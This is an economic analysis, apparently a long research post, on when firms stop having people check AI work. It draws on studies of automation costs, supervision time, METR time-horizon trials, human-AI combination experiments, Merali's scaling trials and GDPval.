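The last tenth of the work is worth only $1,440 a year to each bakery, but the cost of automating it doesn't rise with the number of bakeries. Full automation is the better choice when there are at least 278 bakeries.

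Li and colleagues find the same reversal. If all firms in an industry group share systems, 96.7% of vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating. If the whole economy shares them, the figure is 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8 points of it. They describe partial automation as often the long-run outcome, but in their calculations it dominates only when firms don't share. They treat economy-wide sharing as an upper limit, however, and some work isn't worth fully automating even with industry-wide sharing. Airport security screeners sort images into a handful of categories, and nearly all their vision work is worth fully automating. Wildlife biologists choose among more than 250 categories, and less than half of their vision work is worth automating, all of it only partially.

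### When someone else has paid for the training

General models such as Claude and GPT spread the cost of training even more widely, since their makers have already paid for it and charge customers by use. A single bakery could afford to use a system that no bakery would build for itself. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" on reasonably complex vision tasks. The paper excludes such models because it covers systems trained for one task.

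Their result therefore applies mainly to the cost of adapting a general model to one firm. In the earlier research, this cost remained even though general vision models existed, and Brookings reports that even a firm with over a million workers would be too small to justify automating its last 15% of vision work. A model that takes instructions in plain language should need less adaptation than one that needs thousands of labelled images. But somebody still has to write down the firm's unwritten rules, connect the model to the firm's records and show that it works there. The rising cost of accuracy still gives AI companies a reason to stop improving it at some point, but they can spread that cost over all their customers.

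The model also leaves out the time needed to confirm answers that are already right, which matters more for general AI. When the AI gives the biologist a list of five species, she assumes the right one is on it. To be sure, she would have to consider the other 495. Including this time would make partial automation less attractive compared with both doing the work by hand and automating it fully.

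### People's time as the limit

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, puts checking at the centre. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking it is

(expert's wage × time until the truth comes out) / expert's experience

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while a start-up investor may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because the checker stays responsible throughout. Experts can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait, but they charge more. If one expert checks twice as fast as another but earns three times as much per hour, each of her checks costs 50% more.

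In this model, AI work counts towards output only if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage and a person can check it for less than the firm is willing to pay. Better AI makes only the first condition easier to meet, so the human attention available for checking limits the gains. At the translation firm, a translator can review three books in the time it takes to translate one, so moving every translator to reviewing can at most triple the number of books, however fast the AI is.

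However, the formula for the cost of checking leaves out the AI's error rate, and in the model, unchecked work adds nothing to output, no matter how accurate it is. But the translation firm gained from printing unchecked sentences once 97.4% of them were right. The model's assumption is reasonable where nobody can find out the error rate, as with decisions that take years to prove good or bad. For invoices or translations, a firm can measure the error rate on a sample, so the model overstates how long checking remains the limit.

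### Hiring a coworker who needs supervision

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, compare using AI to taking on a coworker. Supervising the AI takes time the worker could spend on her own tasks, so she starts using it only when an hour of supervision yields more than an hour of her own work would. They define capability as the amount of work the AI does per hour of supervision.

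Near this entry threshold, small improvements make the AI useful for many more mixes of work. Koren and colleagues measure the mismatch between what the AI does and what the worker most needs as an angle, from 0 degrees for a perfect match to 90 for no use at all. An AI 1% above the threshold for a perfect match is worth using at mismatches up to 8 degrees. At 4% above the threshold, the limit is 16 degrees, and at twice the threshold it is 60. They suggest this could explain sudden waves of adoption. But the angle may overstate the effect. If a job has three kinds of task and AI tools are spread evenly over all possible mixes, the number of useful tools rises only in proportion to the capability above the threshold. With more kinds of task, it rises more slowly at first.

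Value doesn't jump at the threshold, just as it doesn't when the translation firm stops checking. Above the threshold, the worker uses the AI for part of the work, and she lets it do everything only if it passes a second, higher threshold. If the AI can't do some essential part of the job, she never lets it do the whole job.

Suppose each of a bookkeeper's clients needs an hour of posting bills and an hour of conversation, and the AI can only post bills. Working alone, she serves four clients in an eight-hour day. With the AI, she can serve 4.6 if supervising it takes 45 minutes per client, 5.3 if it takes 30 minutes, 6.4 if it takes 15, and eight if it needs no supervision. Each quarter of an hour saved adds more clients than the one before, so her output is convex in supervision time saved. But Koren and colleagues define capability as the amount of work the AI does per hour of supervision,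 and her output is concave in that measure. Going from one client's bills per hour of supervision to two adds 1.3 clients a day, and going from two to three adds only 0.7.

### How much time does supervision take?

The best-known measurement comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers carried out 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

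Screen recordings show that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take about 8% longer than it does without AI. The programmers also spent time writing instructions and lost time on suggestions they threw away, so review time alone understates how much time oversight took.

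A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both margins of error include no change. The true saving is probably larger, because many programmers refused to give up AI for the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to programming in late 2026, though the first trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

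METR (2026) also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. METR considers these estimates a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. One reason it may be lower is that AI changes what people choose to work on. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build a dashboard that she would never have built by hand. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed.

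### Does the human improve the result?

Checking is worth paying for only if it improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, an arrangement close to checking the AI's work.

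On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

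In the hotel case, reviewers changed some right answers to wrong ones, so checking made the results worse and would do so even if the reviewers worked for free. The three-method model in the section on when to stop checking leaves out this harm, because it assumes that reviewers at worst miss errors. The case supports the threshold view, because once AI is clearly better than the people checking it, a firm that removes them saves their wages and improves its results.

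Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same for generative AI, in 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that AI agents searched for and analysed. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. All these experiments measure average performance, so they don't show whether a person who slightly lowers accuracy might still be worth paying because she catches one disastrous mistake.

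### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers normally review one another's changes, submitted as pull requests, before adding them to shared software. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), they spend 10% to 15% of their time on these reviews. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people go through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

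If every round takes equally long, this adds less than two percentage points to the share of working time spent on reviews. The number of changes matters much more. A programmer who spends five hours a week on reviews would need nearly 17 if AI tripled the number of changes and each took 11.8% longer to review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output by May 2026, based on data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. These data can't separate the effects of AI from other changes at the same companies.

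Many teams respond by reviewing less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by AI agents for 23%, and reviews by people for the remaining 16%. People may have read some of the other code without commenting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that teams accept agents' changes faster than people's on average, even though changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. One possible reason is that agents' changes are smaller. None of these studies timed the reviewers, so they are only indirect evidence of what checking costs.

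### Can machines do the checking?

AI can check AI, which is the most direct reply to the argument from scarce attention. Suppose 5% of an AI translator's sentences are wrong, and an AI checker corrects 80% of the errors. That leaves 1% of the sentences wrong, well below the 2.6% at which the translation firm can stop paying human reviewers. If a second checker corrects 80% of the remaining errors, 0.2% of the sentences are still wrong.

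Adding AI checkers works only if they miss different things. If one sentence in a hundred contains an error that no AI system notices, the first checker leaves errors in 1.8% of sentences, the second leaves them in 1.16%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 1%. The firm can still stop human review if an error costs $50, but not if it costs $500, because it can then accept errors in at most 0.24% of sentences. Catalini and colleagues warn of such shared blind spots. Using a different company's AI as the checker may help, but *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that this happened in only about 1.6% of pull requests by identified agents. AI reviewers can also create work for people, who have to read even the suggestions they don't adopt. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of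 human reviewers'.

Another reply is that much work takes little effort to check. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and use it to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread. Once a check becomes a standard test, a machine can run it, and people need to judge only what the test leaves out, which can be substantial. Becker and colleagues describe early findings that AI agents could often write code that did the main thing asked, but typically left out documentation or tests that the project required.

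The strongest reply is that falling error rates can make checking unnecessary. But the error rate has to fall on the work that firms give to AI. If firms give better models harder tasks, the share of results that need correcting may hardly change.

### When the law requires a person

None of these replies applies where a law or contract requires a person to check every result. The required checking costs the same whether one result in ten is wrong or one in a million. If the translation firm had to have a person review every book, it would save at most $12,000 per book out of a possible $18,000, however good the AI became. Each book would also still need 100 hours of human work, so output could grow only as fast as the supply of reviewers. And if the AI had become better than people at the task, the required review could also lower quality.

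A firm's liability costs, by contrast, fall as its mistakes become rarer, even if each mistake costs as much as before. The firm can also pass the risk on. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell AI work with a promise to cover losses from errors, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". The price of that promise should fall with the error rate, but only once the seller has a long enough record to establish that rate. For a mistake that happens once in 100,000 cases and costs millions, collecting that record could take years, and until then a human checker may be cheaper than the insurance.

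Requiring professionals to sign work constrains them less than requiring them to check it. An accountant who must sign every set of accounts but can decide how closely to read them will read less closely as the AI improves, until clients are paying her mainly to take the blame for any errors.

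## Would many jobs cross the threshold together or one after another?

AI can do a task unsupervised early on if a mistake costs $5, but never if the law requires a person to check the work. Thousands of tasks fall between these extremes. How far apart their thresholds are determines whether the economy goes through one big change or a long series of small ones.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, and AI saves $1 million a year on each task whose threshold it has passed on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on a score of 160. In the narrow version, about 95% of them lie between 155 and 165 (a standard deviation of 2.5 points). In the wide version, the same share lies between 140 and 180 (a standard deviation of 10). The table shows total annual savings in millions of dollars.

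| Index score | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 0 | 23 |
| 145 | 0 | 67 |
| 150 | 0 | 159 |
| 155 | 23 | 309 |
| 160 | 500 | 500 |
| 165 | 977 | 691 |
| 170 | 1,000 | 841 |
| 175 | 1,000 | 933 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 977 |

How much each extra point on the index adds to total savings depends on how many tasks have their threshold at that score. Whatever the spread of thresholds, the gain per point grows until the index reaches the most common threshold and shrinks after that. If the index rose ten points a year, most of the change would take one year with the narrow spread and four with the wide one.

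In most of the models so far, a firm's saving rises gradually from the threshold instead of jumping. This makes little difference to the total. If each saving rises evenly over the next five points, the total turns concave at 162.5 instead of 160. The turning point can move much further if harder tasks are worth more. If a task's worth doubles with every five points of difficulty, the turning point moves to about 174 in the version with widely spread thresholds, but only to 161 in the narrow version. In an economy with widely spread thresholds, total savings could then still be rising at an increasing rate after AI had taken over nine tenths of the tasks.

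Jobs can cross closer together than tasks do, because a job stops needing a person only when AI passes the threshold of its hardest task. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random from the wide version. The middle 90% of tasks cross between scores of 144 and 176, while the middle 90% of jobs cross between 171 and 188, about half the range. By the time AI can do half the jobs without people, it can do 97% of the tasks. This result depends on jobs being random mixtures of tasks. If all 20 tasks in a job had the same threshold, job crossings would be as spread out as task crossings.

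### Rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) present the broadest data on how success varies between tasks. They selected tasks from the O*NET catalogue for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

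Across more than 60,000 ratings on 6,648 tasks, 60% of the answers were usable, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. A tenfold increase in the time a person needs for a task lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and in roughly half of the 22 job families, length made no clear difference. But average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks included only work that a model could do in text.

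Among the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on tasks of other lengths rose at a similar pace. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which a new generation of models suddenly succeeds at a narrow group of tasks where earlier ones nearly always failed. They conclude that AI is unlikely to go from doing a narrow group of tasks poorly to doing them better than workers within a single year.

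### Why METR's curves are steeper

METR's tests of software tasks look more like waves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits each model with a curve that is equivalent to

success rate = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At β = 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, which is the ratio that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes from METR's results. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is flatter. In METR (2026), its 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon a little over one. Part of that flatness comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which pull the whole curve down at the short end.

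Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data with their own method and found that making a task ten times longer lowered success from 60% to about 34%, compared with 53% in their survey. Removing METR's shortest tasks, some of which take only seconds, left the curve nearly as steep. Fitting each model separately also made little difference. Errors in workers' estimates of task length would flatten the survey's curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They suspect that the tasks differ, because METR's usually have one definite outcome, such as a fixed bug, while there are many acceptable ways to write a staff memo.

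The survey's format probably matters as well. The researchers told models to answer in at most 700 words, and the average computing task in the survey takes a person 20 hours. Mertens and colleagues say the limit, if anything, should have hurt models' performance on the longer tasks. But it also makes those tasks smaller, and a 20-hour task may not be much harder than a 20-minute one when the prompt supplies all the information and the answer fits on a page or two.

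Even in METR's own data, the time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Short software tasks that take people quite different amounts of time probably came within AI's reach at nearly the same point.

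Success rates that change little with task length can therefore still change sharply with some other property of the tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an average near 50% described few of them. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the 60% could likewise mean that models get every task right 60% of the time, or that they always get 60% of tasks right and always fail the rest. In the second case, a firm could already leave much of the work unchecked if it could find out which tasks the models always get right.

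### How far apart would the crossings be?

A flat curve is also weaker evidence for gradual change than it looks. The table shows what the two sets of results imply if the log-odds of success keep rising at a steady rate. For the survey, the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. For METR, the calculation uses the refitted slope and a four-month doubling time from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

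| | Mertens and colleagues | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for success on one task to rise from 10% to 90% | 12 years | 4.5 years |
| Delay before a task ten times longer reaches the same success rate | 9 months | 13 months |

In the survey, success rates rise slowly on each task, but they rise together across tasks of very different lengths. If all tasks needed the same success rate to run unsupervised, nearly all of them, from those taking a few minutes to those taking several days, would reach that rate within about two and a half years. This pattern rules out a sudden leap on one task but makes it more likely that many tasks reach a given level together.

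Jobs would cross the threshold at different times because they don't all need the same success rate. The translation firm, for instance, has to keep checking translations for longer where errors are expensive. At the survey's pace, a task that needs 99% success would cross more than six years after an equally hard one that needs 90%. Even at METR's faster pace, the delay would be about two and a half years.

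The kind of work seems to matter about as much. OpenAI tested agents on its own research tasks for the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Measured as a ratio of odds, the gap between 79% and 25% is about as large as the gap between 99% and 90%, and it occurs within a single company.

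METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provides similar evidence. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The thresholds look widely spread. Differences in length separate tasks by months, while differences in the type of work and in how serious mistakes are separate them by years. These are rough extrapolations from short histories, and Mertens and colleagues regard their projection of success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks by 2030 as the fast end of what is plausible. The last few percentage points of success matter most for unsupervised work, and the forecast for them depends most on the choice of curve.

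### From a good answer to a finished job

The survey measures something easier than unsupervised work, because a usable answer is a single piece of text that an experienced person has already read and accepted. That person may also have missed errors that would surface later. None of the tasks involved opening files, using software or going back to a colleague with a question. The initial screening also removed tasks that looked unsuitable for language models, so the results don't show how far behind those tasks are.

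*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares how models perform on internal work at OpenAI and Google with what their benchmark scores would predict. The predicted task length at 80% success is 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times the actual length at Google. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is only about 12 minutes. If that figure and the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks describe the same agents, success at OpenAI falls with task length at least as steeply as in METR's refitted data. The survey's flat curve would then be due more to its short written answers than to differences between real work and benchmarks.

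The 80% horizon is sensitive to impossible tasks, though. If 15% of a company's internal tasks are impossible as described, an agent needs to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. The direction of his result is still consistent with METR's experience. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound because agents had rarely done as well in real settings.

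### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

Even with widely spread thresholds, value could jump if firms were slow to use the weaker systems and quick to use the stronger ones. This is the argument behind the "sonic boom" in Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner expects that firms will need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work on new procedures and infrastructure, to get much value from models short of a drop-in remote worker. The remote worker will need far less, because a firm can bring it in like a new employee. He thinks it plausible that models will improve faster than firms can do this work. If they do, most of the earlier models' value will still be unrealized when the remote worker arrives, so the value generated could jump.

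Suppose an office spends $1 million a year on work that people can do remotely. Today's AI could save $400,000 a year of this, but only after a five-year reorganisation, with the yearly saving growing by $80,000 each year. At the start of the fourth year, an AI remote worker becomes available that could save $900,000 a year. The table gives yearly savings in thousands of dollars.

| Year | AI could save | AI does save, if the remote worker needs no integration | AI does save, if integration takes another five years |
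| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| 4 | 900 | 900 | 372 |
| 5 | 900 | 900 | 504 |
| 8 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Potential savings from AI jump by $500,000 whether or not the remote worker needs integration. If it needs none, actual savings jump by $660,000, because the office also gains the $160,000 it hadn't yet saved with the older system. If it needs as much integration as the older system did, actual savings don't jump at all. The boom therefore depends on the difference in integration effort, and only partly on how good the remote worker is.

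Weaker models need laborious integration in many offices, but much less in software. Programmers' work is already on a computer, often with automatic tests, so an agent can start on it quickly. Udinmwen reports that researchers at OpenAI are using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Where firms already get this much out of imperfect systems, less value is left for a later jump. Integration is a bigger obstacle elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues gave models all the information each task required, but warn that doing the same in a real firm may be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation.

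The weakest premise is that an AI remote worker would avoid most of this effort. Aschenbrenner's remote worker would need to know the firm as well as someone a month into the job, keep working on a project for weeks, and use a computer as a person does. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people with little knowledge of the firm, such as new hires, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI can do a day's work for an experienced employee. A remote worker would also rely on operating a computer by sight to use a firm's existing programs. In METR's 2025 follow-up work on other fields, horizons for this skill were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, though models have improved since.

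Permission is a separate obstacle. An AI bookkeeper needs access to the bank account, authority to pay bills up to some limit, and a person who answers for its mistakes. Human bookkeepers need these too, but firms have references, contracts and the threat of dismissal to help them decide whom to trust. Using thousands of copies of the same system also changes the security risk, because a forged invoice that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest. A capable enough system could do much of its own integration by reading old files, questioning the staff and writing down the unwritten rules, but the firm would still have to authorize its access to the bank account.

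OpenAI should be one of the easiest places to drop in an AI worker, since it built the system and its staff know how to use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Use of coding agents was growing faster among researchers than on other teams, so adoption was uneven even within OpenAI. The company also expected bottlenecks to keep overall research progress slower than the growth in code and experiments. This isn't yet a fair test of the sonic boom, because the intern falls short of the worker that Aschenbrenner described and expected by the end of 2027.

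His remaining premise, that models improve faster than firms reorganise, has the best support. Models' time horizons double within months, while offices can take years to change who does what and who may approve it. But slow reorganisation supports his conclusion only if firms can use the remote worker without reorganising.

### The dip before the gain

Slow reorganisation also distorts the figures that would show a jump. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips after a major technology arrives and later rises above its old path. The dip occurs because firms spend time and money on training, new procedures and software, and the statistics include most of that spending but few of the assets it creates.

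An office that produces $1 million of work a year might have its staff spend a tenth of their time writing down rules and setting up AI agents. Recorded output falls to $900,000. Two years later, the same staff produce $1.2 million. Output has risen 33% from its low, but it is only 20% higher than before the setup work began. Someone who saw only the rise might attribute it to a sudden improvement in AI, even if the models hadn't changed.

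The J-curve counts against a jump in AI's actual earnings, because an office has to pay for changes before it benefits from them. A jump in what AI could earn is still possible, since that depends only on the systems available. Some of the spending also helps with later systems. An office that has already documented its rules and decided what an agent may approve can adopt a better system sooner than one that hasn't. But firms that expect a drop-in AI worker before long have a reason to put off this tedious preparation, which leaves more value unrealized when the drop-in worker arrives.

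New firms can avoid much of the reorganisation. An accounting start-up that uses AI agents from its first day has no old procedures to replace, so it could get the full savings long before established firms do. It would still have to persuade its rivals' clients to hand over their bank details and books.

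## How much more are better models worth in experiments?

Researchers can measure what a better model is worth without waiting for firms to reorganise, by giving people the same work but different models and comparing the results. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, ran two such trials and published both under the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*.

In the first trial, in 2024, 300 professional translators did 1,800 short translations from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one text without help, then five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, with none. Three experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each text with an average grade of 6 or more. For every tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model, translators took 12.3% less time, scored a quarter of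 a point higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. The time saving was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on the first text and 4.9% for the faster ones.

Having any model mattered more than having a better one. Translators with AI averaged 414 seconds per text, and those without it averaged 601. That 187-second difference is nearly as much time as four tenfold increases in compute would save. Merali estimates that a model with less than a hundredth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the trial, would deliver 55% of Sonnet's benefit.

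*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (December 2025) reports the second trial, in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes each. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored at least 5 out of 7. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 6.3%, and each year of model progress cut it by 8%.

Both figures are uncertain. If compute made no difference, chance would produce an effect as large as 6.3% about three times in ten. The yearly figure passes the usual statistical test. But the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the figure partly measures the difference between having AI and not having it.

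The headline gain in earnings also needs correcting. Merali reports that access to AI raised total earnings per minute by 146%, but the baseline for that percentage is a regression constant that describes a single reference task. The whole control group averaged $1.34 a minute, and AI added 96 cents, or 71%. The gain also depends on the measure. Without bonuses, pay per minute rose by 50%, although the average time fell by only 6%, a drop that could be due to chance. A few very quick workers can raise average pay per minute a lot, because someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute while someone who takes 50 earns 30 cents.

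AI added $1.58 a minute to earnings on analytical tasks, such as interpreting test results, but only 34 cents on tasks that needed several tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Yearly progress also looked faster on the analytical tasks, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But the two kinds of task gained about equally from each tenfold increase in compute, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The models in the trial could only exchange text with the user and couldn't open the spreadsheet or send the email, so the weak result for those tasks is little evidence of how AI agents, which can do both, would perform.

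### Four more tenfold steps

The table extends both trials by four tenfold increases in compute, for a job that takes 100 minutes with the starting model. The 12.3% for translators comes from fitting a straight line, which subtracts the same number of seconds for each tenfold increase. Fitting a constant percentage reduction to the same data gives 8.9%, so the table shows both.

| Tenfold steps | Translators, straight line | Translators, constant percentage | Consultants, analysts and managers |
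| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| 1 | 88 | 91 | 94 |
| 2 | 75 | 83 | 88 |
| 3 | 63 | 76 | 82 |
| 4 | 51 | 69 | 77 |
| Output per hour after four steps | 2.0 times | 1.45 times | 1.3 times |

Each step saves the same amount of time in the first column and slightly less than the step before in the other two. Output per hour rises faster with each step in all three columns, because each minute saved is a larger share of a shorter job. The fourth step adds 2.7 times as much output as the first step in the first column, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much in the other two. The linear trend in the first column can't continue for long, since it would bring the time to zero after about eight steps. The translation trial covered a little over two steps, too few to show which curve is right.

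All three curves are steeply concave when plotted against compute itself. Output rises 30% when compute rises ten-thousandfold, an elasticity of only about 0.03. But this is the value to one worker who already uses AI. Total value would grow faster if better models also attracted more users or took on more kinds of work.

Merali projects that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. This assumes that AI can help with a fifth of tasks, and that the time each of those takes keeps falling by 8% a year. The projection starts from a gain of 81%, which depends on the same regression constant as the 146%. Starting from 50% instead would lower the projection to about 14%. In both versions people still do every task, so neither accounts for a threshold at which AI works alone.

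### Did people hold the models back?

For the analytical tasks in the 2025 trial, Merali also had experts grade the quality of answers that the models produced without human help. These grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people working with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. People improved the weaker models' answers, which scored about 3.5 on their own, but made the stronger models' answers worse.

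Suppose a firm can use either a person's AI-assisted work or the model's own answer. On Merali's fitted line, the model's own answer is better once training compute exceeds about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A better model doesn't improve the best available work until that point, after which each tenfold increase in compute raises quality by half a point, provided nobody edits the answer. The firm also no longer pays for the person's time. This is the most direct experimental support for the threshold claim, but it concerns grades, and nobody estimated the monetary value of the difference between a 4 and a 6.

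The evidence is also limited. The models alone produced only 109 graded answers, and compute explained 9% of the variation in their grades. For assisted work, the margin of error includes a rise of up to about a quarter of a point per tenfold increase in compute, half the rate for the models alone.

The pay scheme explains some of the flatness. A grade of 5 earned as much as a 7, so participants had no financial reason to improve work that was already good enough for a 5. But the average grade was below 5, and with the strongest models many participants could have earned more, in less time, by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Some may have been afraid to because Merali withheld pay for grades of 0 and 1, which typically went to work that ignored the instructions or showed signs of bot use.

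The text-only interface is a weaker explanation because these tasks needed no other tools. The chat format may still have mattered if people asked about one part of the task at a time, whereas the model working alone got the whole brief. Participants also rated their use of the AI at only 3.6 out of 5, and those who hardly used it would have done about equally well with any model.

People probably did cap the gain, since Vaccaro and colleagues found the same loss across many experiments in which the AI was better than the person. But the cap isn't universal, because assisted quality rose with compute in the translation trial. Perhaps this is because a translator can check a sentence against the original, whereas a consultant has no original to check a recommendation against.

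### GDPval and the price of review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI test that compares AI's work with experts' work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces a deliverable such as a price quote, a report or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison. The main score is the share of tasks on which the AI's deliverable was rated at least as good as the expert's.

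Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in October 2025, at 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

Work that loses to an expert's may still be usable, so this score isn't a success rate. When experts re-examined deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often called them acceptable but worse than the human version. They judged about 29% of these deliverables unfit for use, including the 3% that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so at most 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and at most 2% were catastrophic.

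To estimate savings, Patwardhan and colleagues suppose that an expert reviews the AI's work and redoes the task by hand if it isn't better than a human's. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the model's win rate and H the cost of doing the task by hand. This is the formula for checked work at the translation firm, with failed work costing as much to redo as to do from scratch. On average H was $361 and R was $86, and M was under a dollar for the OpenAI models tested. They also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, which costs (M + R)/w. The table gives the saving per task under both methods, leaving out M.

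| Win rate | Model | One attempt, then by hand | Retry until one passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | GPT-4o | −$41 | −$327 |
| 29.1% | o4-mini | $19 | $65 |
| 39% | GPT-5 | $55 | $140 |
| 60% | GPT-5.2 Pro | $131 | $218 |
| 80% | | $203 | $254 |
| 100% | | $275 | $275 |

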